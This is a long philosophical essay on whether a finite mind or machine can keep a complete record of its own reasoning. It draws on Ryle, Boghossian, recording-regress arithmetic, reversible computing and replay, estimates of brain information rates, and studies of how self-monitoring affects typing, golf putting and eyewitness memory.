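Ryle extended the argument from logic to everything people do intelligently. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent only if the person has first considered a rule or principle for it. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from it, and a man must attend to a moral command in his head before he swims out to save someone from drowning.

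But people can consider rules well or badly. The rescuer knows thousands of rules and has to think of a relevant one, rather than a recipe or a law of logic. If he can only choose intelligently by first considering how to choose, he needs another thought before that one, and so on without end. He then has to apply the rule, which is too general to cover every detail of the situation. Ryle remarks that a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general merely by endorsing Clausewitz's principles of strategy. In the earlier lecture he compared the problem to borrowing, because nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money to begin with.

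Ryle accepted that people often plan, and that a chess player may need time to do it. He denied only that prior planning is what makes an action intelligent. A witty person usually can't state any rules for making jokes and doesn't need them.

One objection is that a person can know a rule without calling it to mind. A driver who stops at a red light knows that red means stop, and perhaps this knowledge guides her foot without her separately considering it. If so, the regress never starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* supports a narrow reading of his argument, on which "knowledge-that" means actually considering instructions to guide one's actions. Ryle called the idea that people know such rules "implicitly" a shuffle, because a fool might know all of them implicitly and still act foolishly. That may be true, but it is a different argument that doesn't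 involve an endless series.

The dispute matters little for tracing, since both sides can agree that people act intelligently without first reviewing their grounds. Ryle's example of a clown bears more directly on records. A clown who trips on purpose may move exactly like a man who trips by accident, so a camera can't separately record the clown's skill. For Ryle, the skill is a standing ability that the clown uses when he trips, not a hidden event inside him or any other kind of event. As Ryle put it in the lecture, a tidy room doesn't contain an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy. Similarly, a complete list of the steps in someone's reasoning would contain no entry for her competence.

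### Blind but blameless

Neither Carroll nor Ryle explains why an unchecked step should count as justified. Paul Boghossian takes up this question in *Blind Reasoning* (2003), a two-part exchange with Timothy Williamson. In his example, he knows from a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees on a calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing today. This is modus ponens: from "if p then q" and "p", infer "q". Boghossian asks what entitles him to the conclusion.

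Boghossian argues that a pattern of inference can fail to justify a conclusion even if it never leads from truths to a falsehood. Suppose someone learns that x, y and z are positive whole numbers and that n is a whole number greater than 2, and immediately concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that this inference can't go wrong, but a person who knew nothing of the proof would not be justified in drawing the conclusion.

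Boghossian argues that requiring the reasoner to be able to tell by reflection alone that the premises support the conclusion leads in a circle. Suppose the concert-goer somehow sees that every modus ponens inference is valid. To use this insight, he has to reason that all inferences of this form are valid, that his inference has this form, and that it is therefore valid. But he can't reason that way unless he is already entitled to use modus ponens. Seeing directly that this one inference is valid wouldn't help either, because he would still need another inference to get from "this inference is valid" to "I am justified in believing its conclusion".

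The philosopher Crispin Wright pointed out a way to avoid the circle. Perhaps seeing that a conclusion follows justifies believing it directly, as seeing a blue sky justifies believing that it is blue. Boghossian grants that nobody has refuted this, but finds it hard to believe. He compares it to someone saying it will rain and pointing at dark clouds. The clouds support the forecast only through an inference, even if nobody states it.

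Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be "blind but blameless", meaning that people are entitled to make them without being able to show why. He suggests that an inference is blameless if nobody could have a certain concept without being willing to make it. On this account, nobody could understand "if" without being disposed to infer by modus ponens, so nobody can be blamed for inferring that way. He admits that this can't be true of all concepts. A racist term can have a built-in rule for inferring from a person's nationality that he is cruel, and understanding the term doesn't entitle anyone to that conclusion. Boghossian therefore tries to restrict the suggestion to concepts that don't commit their users to a doctrine.

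In his half of *Blind Reasoning*, Williamson argues against the suggestion itself. He says that people with unorthodox views can reject an inference and still have the concept, because they understand a word for it. For instance, a logician who has come to doubt modus ponens presumably still knows what "if" means. Others think blind inference is not enough. Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, argues that being justified in making an inference is worthless unless one can also be justified in claiming it is valid. Markos Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, objects to the widespread assumption that reasoning consists of following rules, because reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own view of the evidence.

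These objections leave it unclear why blind steps are blameless, but they don't cast doubt on the claim that people have to take some steps before endorsing them. For example, a person could meet Demont's demand after drawing the conclusion.

A reasoner can still record such a step. The concert-goer can say that he drew his conclusion from the schedule and the calendar, and he can name the pattern if he has studied logic. A theorem-proving program applies its rule for "if" without first proving that the rule is valid, and it can print a line each time it does so. Achilles's notebook listed everything the Tortoise had accepted, in order, and if the Tortoise had ever concluded Z, one more line would have completed the record. Carroll's puzzle therefore does not support premise 2, because it gives no reason to think that any reasoning is untraceable.

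### Recording the recorder

The recording regress is a better argument for premise 2. The philosopher Kristina Šekrst gives a recent version in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a paper on consciousness and the written reasoning of language models. She suggests that no finite system may be able to report completely on its own workings in real time, because the report would also have to describe how it was itself being produced. A system with limited resources can avoid this only by compressing and selecting what it reports, and she concludes that such a report "distorts by construction".

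That last step goes too far, because a report can be shorter than what it describes without being wrong. If a machine repeats the same step a hundred times, describing the step once and adding "repeated 100 times" leaves nothing out. Even a report that does leave things out can be accurate about what it includes. A road map without footpaths is still accurate about the roads, though it will mislead a walker who assumes it is complete.

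The regress also depends on all of Šekrst's conditions holding. If a report may arrive late, it can be complete up to a certain moment, though it will omit the work of writing it up after that. If a separate machine keeps the record, it has to record only the first machine's steps, so its own can go unrecorded.

Whether a machine can keep a complete record of its own state depends on what counts as complete. Imagine a machine whose whole state consists of 1,000 switches. It can't use all of them for its work and also hold a copy of their settings, since the copy would need another 1,000. But it could work with 500 and use the other 500 to copy the settings of the first. Anyone who knew how the machine was built could then work out the state of all 1,000 switches from the copy, because each switch in the copy has the same setting as the one it records. The machine loses half its working capacity,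 but it doesn't need a second copy to record the first. The recording process needs no record of its own if it is regular enough to be worked out from what it recorded.

Stronger claims of impossibility don't settle the question. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), adds its own result limiting how self-aware an agent can be, but its table of theorems marks the proof as only a sketch. The survey also describes work that builds on the limits David Wolpert found for devices that observe, predict or control the world they are part of. That work ends with a theorem that nothing inside the universe can model the universe completely, but recording one's own reasoning steps is a much smaller task.

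### How the cost adds up

Whether the recording regress is fatal depends on a question the Tortoise asks at the start of Carroll's dialogue. Achilles has just caught the Tortoise, although the race consisted of an infinite series of distances. He explains that he could do it because the distances kept getting smaller. The Tortoise asks what would have happened if they had kept getting larger.

The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose that recording one step of reasoning costs *r* further steps, and that the reasoner records its own recording at the same rate. Then *n* steps of reasoning need *rn* steps to record, those need *r*²*n* steps, and so on:

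*total = n(1 + r + r² + r³ + …)*

When *r* is below 1, each layer of recording is smaller than the last, and the total comes to *n*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 1 or more, the layers never shrink and there is no finite total. For 1,000 steps of reasoning:

| Cost of recording a step (*r*) | Reasoning | Recording it | Recording the recording | All later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | about 1 | about 1,111 |
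| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | no limit | no finite total |

If one step of recording covers ten steps of reasoning, a mind could record everything, including its own recording, with about 11% extra work. If it covers only two steps, the mind would do twice as much work as one that kept no record.

Even when recording takes few steps, a live record is never quite complete, because a reasoner can't take a fraction of a step. With *r* at 0.1, 1,000 steps of reasoning take 100 steps to record, those take 10, and those take 1. Recording that last step would take a tenth of a step. The reasoner can either write one more entry, which is itself unrecorded, or wait until it has enough steps to fill an entry, which leaves those steps unrecorded in the meantime.

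When *r* is greater than 1, the reasoner falls further behind the longer it reasons. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has this problem. After a year of writing his life story, he has only reached the day of his birth, so each day he lives adds roughly another year of writing.

The value of *r* depends on the level of description. Someone who notes "the commute decided it" sums up a lot of mental activity in a few words, so *r* can be small at the level of reasons. But a brain would presumably have to use many other nerve cells to note that one particular cell had fired, which would put *r* well above 1. So a brain could perhaps keep a fairly full record of its reasons, but a complete live record of its own nerve signals looks impossible.

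A reasoner can avoid this problem, whatever the value of *r*, by recording selectively. If it records its reasoning but not its recording, the series stops after two terms and the total is *n*(1 + *r*). With *r* at 2, 1,000 steps of reasoning would take 3,000 steps in total. If it records only a fraction *p* of everything it does, including its recording, the total is *n*/(1 − *pr*), which is finite as long as *pr* is below 1. With *r* still at 2, a reasoner that recorded one step in ten would take 1,250 steps in total for the same 1,000 steps of reasoning.

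A reasoner can also choose what to record by how useful it is. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes a "B-brain", a part of the brain connected only to another part and not to the outside world. It can supervise that other part without understanding how it works, as a manager might, for example by detecting repetition or too much attention to detail. A monitor like this needs only a few signs of trouble, so it could need little computation. With one, the renter could notice that she kept going over the same points about the two flats, but not why she chose the second.

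### Machines that can recover every step

Computer scientists have found ways for a finite machine to recover everything it did, which counts against the broadest version of premise 2.

One of the relevant results removes the suspicion that nothing can contain a full description of itself. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure *f* that works on the text of a program together with some input *x*. There is always a program *e* that does exactly what *f* would do if someone handed it *e*'s own text:

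*e(x) = f(e, x)*

So a program can print its own text, count its own instructions or check itself for errors. The trick is to use the same words twice, once as an instruction and once as a quotation, as in this English sentence:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The reader produces the part missing from the quotation by following the instruction, so the quotation doesn't have to contain a smaller copy of the whole, with a smaller copy inside that, and so on.

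A program's text is not a trace of its run. The text may fill a page while the run takes trillions of steps. A program could use its text to simulate its own earlier steps, but if it tried to simulate its entire run, the simulated program would eventually start the same simulation, and the original would never finish.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that any computation can be done without losing information. Ordinary computers destroy information as they work. If a machine adds 7 and 8, stores 15 and discards the two numbers, nobody can tell from the 15 whether it started with 7 and 8 or with 6 and 9. This loss interested physicists because Rolf Landauer, also at IBM, had argued in 1961 that erasing information always produces some heat. Bennett's machine avoids the loss by recording just enough at each step to undo that step. When it has the answer, it copies the answer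 and runs backwards to the beginning, which clears the record and leaves only the input and the answer.

If someone stopped Bennett's machine before it ran backwards, the history would be a complete trace. The machine needs no second history of how it wrote the first, because writing in a blank space erases nothing, and running in reverse undoes each note along with the step it describes. In the arithmetic above, recording a step therefore takes extra resources, but no more are needed to record the recording itself.

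The history takes up more space with every step. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less space by taking more time. The machine saves its state at a few checkpoints and repeats parts of the computation to recover what lay between them. In the simplest version, a computation of 1,024 segments needs no more than 11 saved checkpoints at once, besides its starting state. But the machine has to run 59,049 segments, forwards or backwards, almost 58 times the original work. Other versions save more checkpoints and repeat less.

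Programmers can get most of this benefit without a reversible machine by using deterministic replay. A digital computer that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs at the same moments will go through the same steps. Suppose a program runs for an hour at a billion steps a second and its only outside inputs are 5,000 keystrokes. It takes 3.6 trillion steps, but the starting state and a list of the timed keystrokes are enough to regenerate any of them. The programmer has to save whatever the program doesn't determine for itself, such as network messages, clock readings and random numbers from an outside source. If several processors share a memory, this includes the order in which they use it. Recording slows programs down, but the size of the log depends on the number of inputs, not the number of steps.

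Replay avoids the recording regress for the same reason the mirror and Bennett's history do. Saving a keystroke takes steps, but the program and the keystroke determine those steps, so the log doesn't need to include them. A program could keep its own log and replay its past in a separate part of its memory, stopping at any step it needed to inspect. Each replay would add to the reasoning it could later replay.

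This gives the machine a full trace only in the weaker senses. The record exists and the machine can consult it, though looking up a late step may take nearly as long as the original run unless the machine saved its state along the way. But a person wouldn't recognise a list of 3.6 trillion machine steps as a reason.

### Knowing a decision before making it

A reasoner also can't always predict where its reasoning is heading, even if it is a perfectly predictable machine. Suppose the renter had a device that announced which flat she would choose before she chose it. She could take whichever flat it didn't name, making the prediction wrong. So no device can predict every decision of someone who hears its predictions and is free to act against them.

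Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, developed a more general argument in *A Turing test for free will* (2012). He treats anyone who makes decisions by reasoning as a kind of computer. Alan Turing had proved that no general method can work out whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so no general method can tell whether an arbitrary decider will ever reach a decision. Even if the decider is sure to decide within a certain time, a theorem from the 1960s implies that a method that can predict the decision of every such decider must sometimes take at least as long as the decision itself. In general, then, a decider can't find out what it will decide any faster than by deciding. Lloyd thinks this is why people feel free, and would feel free even if the laws of physics determined all their choices in advance.

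The words "in general" allow for many easy cases. A renter who always takes the cheapest flat can predict her choice as soon as she sees the prices. The result also doesn't rule out shortcuts that work for most human decisions, because it concerns a method that would have to work for every possible decider. And it limits only prediction. Once the renter has decided, Lloyd's argument doesn't prevent her or anyone else from having a full record of how she did it.

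### Why a brain can't use replay

Premise 2 is therefore true if "access to all of its reasoning" means a live record with a separate entry for everything the reasoner does, including making the entries. No finite reasoner can keep such a record complete, and if each entry takes as much work as the step it records, the reasoner can't even keep up. It also can't have a general method for knowing its conclusions before it reaches them. But premise 2 is false if access means being able to recover every step afterwards, which a finite machine can do with extra storage and time.

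Brains can't use replay, the least demanding way to track reasoning. Replay requires a copy of the starting state, and nobody can copy the state of a living brain in nearly enough detail. It also requires putting the system back into that state, which people can't do to themselves.

Random noise in the brain makes its reasoning harder to replay from a list of inputs. When a signal reaches the junction between two nerve cells, it may or may not release the chemical that carries it across. A replay would have to reproduce each of these chance events, so the list would have to include them along with sights and sounds. Replay saves a lot of storage in a computer because there are few inputs and many steps. In a brain where chance plays a part in almost every step, the list of inputs could be about as long as a full record of the steps.

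So people depend on whatever records their brains made at the time. These are brief and selective, and energy and wiring may also limit how many more the brain could make. If the renter went back to the first flat to find out what had put her off, she would not be in the same state of mind as on her first visit, because she would already have seen the flat and chosen another.

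## Would tracking everything slow a brain down?

Brains have to record their reasoning as it happens, and according to premise 3 of the argument, recording more of it would slow them down. Whether that is true depends on how much information the records contain and how quickly a brain can handle it. Researchers measure information in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

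### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. In one of their examples, a skilled typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist handles about 10 bits per second.

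Slow fingers don't seem to be the main reason the rate is so low. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a competitor who studied it for about 5.5 seconds in one record solve took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second is a round number for rates that vary about tenfold. Their other examples range from about 5 bits per second, for people pressing the key that matches a light, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

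The senses transmit information much faster than people act on it. A single cone, one of the cells that detect colour in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. People act on roughly one bit for every hundred million that reach them, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained why the ratio is so large.

People normally explain themselves by speaking. Christophe Coupé and his colleagues analysed recordings of 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers of all of them convey about 39 bits per second. Zheng and Meister report this figure but say the true rate is lower, because the calculation ignores much of the redundancy in language. Their arithmetic for typing gives 13 bits per second when applied to a lecture at a comfortable 160 words a minute. Bergey and DeDeo also arrived at about 13 bits per second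 for the information in words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

Some neuroscientists think 10 bits per second is far too low for the brain as a whole. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski then published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Cook (2026) cites this reply in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* as an example of how unwelcome the estimate was.

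Much of this dispute is about what to count. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the low figure includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses which face to turn perhaps a few times a second. The figure includes that choice but not the grip, muscle coordination and small corrections that carry it out. Jiang adds that people may have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows in their behaviour, and that its size "remains an empirical question".

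The dispute matters less for tracing than it seems to, because Sauerbrei accepted the low rate for conscious tasks and memories, which a person relies on to explain her reasoning. If the rest of the brain processes more information than Zheng and Meister allow, she has more to explain but can't explain it any faster.

### One second of a brain, and one choice of flat

Suppose someone wanted a record of one second of brain activity at the level of nerve signals, or spikes. The record has to identify the neuron behind each spike. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and picking out one of them takes about 36 bits, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. If each neuron fires once a second on average, the record comes to

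*86 billion spikes × 36 bits ≈ 3.1 trillion bits*

At 39 bits per second, reading it aloud would take about 2,500 years.

The firing rate is the least certain number here. Zheng and Meister say that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, typically fire a few times a second, but most of the brain's neurons are outside it, so the overall average could be lower. The speech rate is also uncertain, so the table uses a range of values for both.

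| Average spikes per neuron per second | Bits in one second's record | Reading time at 39 bits/s | Reading time at 13 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 trillion | 250 years | 760 years |
| 1 | 3.1 trillion | 2,500 years | 7,600 years |
| 5 | 16 trillion | 13,000 years | 38,000 years |

A better code would help a little. The record could list which neurons fired in each millisecond, but not their order within it. At one spike per neuron per second, that would take about 11 bits per spike instead of 36 and cut the reading time to about 800 years. Recording only one neuron in a thousand, with each spike named separately, as before, would still leave almost two years of reading.

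The record could also omit whatever a reader could have predicted. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* applies a similar idea to people following a moving target. It separates what they had already predicted from what they had to process as it happened, and proposes the second as the better measure of mental effort. Nobody knows how far such methods could compress a whole brain's activity. But to fit one second of that activity into an hour of speech, they would have to shrink the record about 22 million times, and a summary that short would hardly be a record of nerve signals.

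Suppose the renter compared her two flats on nine features, as people did in the homes experiment, and wants to report how much each one mattered on a 100-point scale. Specifying one of 100 values takes about 6.6 bits, so the nine weights take about 60 bits. She could say that in a second and a half at 39 bits per second, or in about six seconds at 10. She would probably need longer, because people have no efficient way of saying arbitrary numbers and she also has to name the features, but even a full minute would be short enough for a conversation with her friend.

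One record is about 50 billion times as long as the other, and no plausible change to the firing rate or the speech rate would make them close in length.

### Records that stay inside the head

One objection is that a brain doesn't have to put its record of itself into speech. An aircraft's flight recorder stores far more than its pilots could say, and perhaps a brain could do the same.

Physics leaves plenty of room for this. Landauer said that erasing a bit must produce a minimum amount of heat. From that minimum, *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, would be enough to rewrite 78 billion bits per neuron every second. At that limit, rewriting 3.1 trillion bits per second would need only about a hundred-millionth of a watt.

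Neurons are far less efficient than that. According to Zheng and Meister, a spike carries about two bits to the next neuron, so a typical neuron in the cortex sends perhaps 10 bits per second. At two bits per spike, a 36-bit entry takes 18 more spikes. In the earlier arithmetic, this makes *r*, the extra work of recording a step, 18. The better code lowers it to about 6. Giving every neuron a partner that fires whenever it does might take the fewest extra spikes, with an *r* of 1, but the brain would then need twice as many neurons.

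These spikes take energy. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the brain's 20 watts goes to spikes and their immediate effects. The partner scheme would add 10 watts, and the 18-spike scheme would add 180, which is more than an adult's whole body uses at rest. If the brain had to stay within its present energy budget, it could use only 1/(1 + *r*) of its spikes for reasoning, which is half under the partner scheme and one in 19 under the 18-spike scheme. A brain reasoning with a nineteenth of its usual activity would presumably think more slowly or less well. With an unlimited food supply, it could grow extra tissue for the records and reason as fast as before, so tracking would slow the brain only because its energy and space are limited.

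Spikes also vanish as soon as they occur, so the brain would have to store the record in a more lasting form. Neuroscientists generally think that memories are stored in synapses, the junctions between neurons. Zheng and Meister multiply about 100 trillion synapses by 5 bits each for an upper limit of 500 trillion bits, or about 50 terabytes. They consider even this a vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of connections would make a working brain. A record of 3.1 trillion bits per second would fill all of it in under three minutes, even if the synapses stored nothing else.

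A brain could save space by keeping only the last few seconds of its record and overwriting the rest. Ten seconds would take about 6% of the upper limit. But this wouldn't reduce the signalling, and it would require trillions of synapses to change repeatedly within seconds without disturbing anything else they do.

A brain could also track itself at levels between nerve signals and reasons, and the amount to record falls quickly at higher levels. The primary visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, consists of modules of about 100,000 neurons. If the whole brain were built that way, which it isn't, it would have 860,000 modules. Recording each one's overall activity on a 100-point scale, ten times a second, would take about 57 million bits per second. Saying one second of that record aloud would still take 17 days, but the synapses could in principle hold about a hundred days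 of it. The demands of storage and signalling are therefore a good reason for a brain not to record its nerve signals, but a weaker reason not to keep a rough map of which parts were busy. To interpret the map, the brain's owner would also need a theory of what the parts do, as Minsky argued about wiring.

### What the cost doesn't explain

A record of reasons requires few resources by all these measures. If the renter made a nine-feature choice every waking minute for 80 years and stored all the weights, she would use about 1.7 billion bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the upper limit. The energy needed is probably negligible too. Cook notes that solving cognitive problems raises the brain's energy demand only marginally.

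The circuits needn't be large, either. Zheng and Meister describe a model by the neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang that uses only 2,000 simulated neurons to reproduce many features of how monkeys make simple perceptual decisions. Hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A circuit that kept track of nine weights might be larger, but it is hard to see why a brain with 86 billion neurons wouldn't have room for one.

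The most serious drawback is the time it would take, because people seem to do their deliberate thinking one thing at a time. Someone who has to respond to two tasks at once reliably delays the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible lines of play one after another. Zheng and Meister find this puzzling given how many neurons are available, and they know of no convincing explanation. But if examining one's reasons uses the same single channel as reasoning, then reviewing 60 bits at 10 bits per second would interrupt the reasoning for six seconds. The renter can spare six seconds. A driver deciding whether to brake can't, though he could review the decision after stopping if he remembers enough of it. Bit counts can help predict when monitoring would slow people down, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

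The size of a record therefore doesn't easily explain what people get wrong about their own choices. In the homes experiment, people reported their weights better than their rule for combining them, yet naming one of six rules takes less than 3 bits, about a twentieth of what the weights take. If people left out whatever took the most bits to report, they would have known the rule and been vague about the weights.

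The same is true of influences that nobody has listed in advance. In Twenty Questions, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one item from about a million. The renter could therefore name a dim hallway, out of a million things that might have swayed her, in about 20 bits, which would take two seconds even at the slow rate.

Finding the right item is harder than naming it. To learn whether the dark hallway made a difference, she would have to know what she would have chosen if it had been bright. Even if she could rerun the choice in her head in one second, changing one detail each time, testing a million details would take eleven and a half days. An exhaustive search for the causes of a choice is too slow for anyone to attempt, so one version of the argument about speed does apply to reasons.

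But to find a main cause, people need only a way to test the most likely candidates, not an exhaustive search. They can also get the cause wrong even when someone else suggests it, as the shoppers in the stocking study did when the interviewer suggested position. The shoppers had plenty of capacity for a yes-or-no answer, but they could have learned it only by comparing other arrangements of the table.

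## Does watching one's own thinking make it worse?

Even a record of only a few bits could do harm if making it disturbs the reasoning it describes. According to premise 4 of the argument, a mind that tracked more of itself would make more mistakes or break down more easily. Minsky similarly remarked that one part of a mind may change another part's state by probing it.

To test this, researchers need a form of fragility they can measure. They can check whether people make more errors when they monitor or explain what they are doing, and whether monitoring makes them do worse under pressure, such as when money is at stake. Many choices have no correct answer, so researchers have to ask instead whether people regret the choice later, or whether experts would have chosen differently. Slowness alone doesn't count as fragility, because someone who takes twice as long to reach the same answer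 bears the burden described in premise 3, but her reasoning is no more fragile.

### Practised skills

Some of the clearest evidence for premise 4 comes from typing. In 2009 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump showed skilled typists single words, each with a cue to type either the whole word or only the letters that belong to one hand. The hand cues slowed the typists markedly and led to more errors. Typists had no such trouble when colours marked the letters to type, so leaving out letters wasn't the problem. Attending to their hands seems to have been enough to slow them, since they also slowed down when they had no keystrokes to hold back.

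Logan and Crump proposed that typing involves an outer loop that supplies the words and an inner loop that turns each word into keystrokes. The outer loop normally has no information about which hand does what. To get that information, a typist has to watch the inner loop's output, and she slows her typing so that she can stop a wrong keystroke in time. *Non-dominant hand contractions do not facilitate performance under pressure* cites other evidence that the loops are separate, including that skilled typists have little explicit knowledge of where the keys are. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) extends the account to musicians and drivers, and cites a 2011 study by Tapp and Logan as evidence that thinking about a skill impairs it. The 2011 study came from Logan's laboratory, so it is not an independent replication.

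But typists monitor their hands all the time without harm. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (Frith, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly corrected some of the errors on typists' screens and inserted others that the typists had not made. Typists slowed down after their real errors, even the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones. Yet many of them accepted blame for the inserted errors and never noticed the corrections. Some part of each typist accurately tracked her keystrokes, but she relied on the screen when she reported on them. So the disruption in Logan and Crump's experiment probably came from involving the typist's attention, not from monitoring itself.

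Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, found a similar disruption in golf. They asked 21 experienced student golfers to putt a ball so that it stopped on a target between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. In one condition, the golfers said "stop" at the moment the club finished its swing. In the other, they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" when they heard a particular one. The ball stopped an average of 19.4 cm from the target when they monitored their swing and 13.7 cm when they listened to tones, compared with 15.1 cm in practice. The difference between the two conditions was 1.26 standard deviations, where psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Having a second task can't by itself explain the result, since the golfers also had to listen and speak in the tone condition.

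In a second experiment, ten novice and ten experienced soccer players, all right-footed, dribbled a ball around six cones with each foot separately. As they dribbled, they either kept track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball or listened for a particular word.

| Average time in seconds | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced players, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
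| Experienced players, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novices, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attending to the foot slowed experienced players when they used their right foot but sped them up when they used their left. The same people did both, so the difference can't be due to personality or general talent. It probably depends on how much practice each foot had had. Everyone did the practice runs first, so some of the later improvement may be due to warming up. Comparing the last two columns is safer because the researchers varied the order of those conditions.

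One explanation, proposed by the sports psychologist Rich Masters and his colleagues, is that attention breaks a smooth routine back into the separate steps a beginner would use. Each step then has to start separately, which takes time and allows an error between any two steps. A novice has no smooth routine to break up, so attention does her no harm and may help her choose the next step. This explanation fits well with Ericsson and Simon's comparison of a practised skill to a compiled program.

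Other researchers have found the same split between experts and novices. According to Gray (2011), experts get fewer hits or successful putts when they focus on their movements, while less skilled performers do worse when something distracts them. However, many of these experiments are small, and related research has turned out to badly exaggerate its effects. For two decades, sports scientists reported that people perform better when they attend to the effects of a movement, such as the motion of the club, than to the movement itself. In 2024 Brad McKay and his colleagues reanalysed that research and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, which reduced the average benefit to performance to 0.01 standard deviations. This doesn't refute the typing or golf results, because they involve a different comparison, but it is a reason to distrust the exact size of effects measured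 in ten or twenty people.

The golfers in Beilock and colleagues' experiment also had to watch for the instant the club stopped, which golfers may have little reason to notice. Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2016), in *Evidence for Skill Level Differences in the Thought Processes of Golfers*, had six high-skilled and six low-skilled players think aloud over six holes, and found that the better players' thoughts centred more on planning. So experts do think about their game, but about where the ball should go. The typing and golf experiments made experts attend to details of movement that they normally ignore.

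### Choking under pressure

Athletes and musicians sometimes fail at things they have done thousands of times. Psychologists call this choking, which DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) describe as performing below one's abilities because of pressure to succeed. One theory is that pressure makes people watch themselves. If so, choking is an everyday example of the kind of fragility in premise 4.

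Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested this theory in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001). According to Scientific American, they trained 54 novices to putt well. One group practised normally, another practised while doing a distracting task, and a third practised in front of a camera after hearing that a golf professional would critique the recording. When the golfers were later put under pressure, training with a distraction did not prevent choking, but training in front of the camera did. Beilock and Carr also found no choking in a kind of mental arithmetic with letters, which people still had to work out step by step.

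This experiment supports the theory that self-consciousness causes choking, but it is also a problem for premise 4. If people can get used to watching themselves, they may choke because they practised under different conditions from those they had to perform in. The filmed golfers may instead have just got used to being nervous. Either way, some practice with self-monitoring seems to have removed the harm, which would be surprising if monitoring always made a skill unreliable.

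Beilock's later work also suggests that experts do worse when they have time to think. In a 2008 study described by Scientific American, novice golfers struggled when they had to putt quickly, but experts did worse when they took their time.

Not everyone accepts that choking comes from watching oneself. *Choking Under Pressure*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes the rival "distraction theory", in which pressure fills people's minds with worries about failure and leaves too little attention for the task. *Facing the fear*, a review of research on musicians, notes that researchers have increasingly turned to distraction theories in the last decade. If those theories are right, choking doesn't support premise 4, because performers who choke are attending too little to the task.

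Both theories may be partly right. DeCaro and colleagues had people learn to sort patterns into categories, a task that involves no physical skill. Offering a reward for good results made people worse at sorting by a simple rule they could put into words. Filming them made them worse at sorting that depended on combining features in a way people can't easily describe. Sorting is closer to reasoning than putting is, so this is better evidence that being watched can harm some kinds of thinking. But *Pressure in the spotlight*, published in January 2026, notes that most research on this type of failure still concerns physical skills.

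### Describing faces and explaining tastes

Researchers have also tested whether people do worse after putting something into words. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed students a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who had done an unrelated writing task. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called the effect verbal overshadowing.

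Later studies mostly found smaller effects, and some found none. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) describes how a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment with a shared, preregistered procedure. Participants watched a 44-second video, spent five minutes describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, and then chose from eight photographs or said that the robber wasn't there. By mistake, participants in the first version described the robber straight after the video, then did a crossword puzzle for 20 minutes before the line-up. In this version, run by 31 laboratories, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, compared with 22 in the most similar original experiment.

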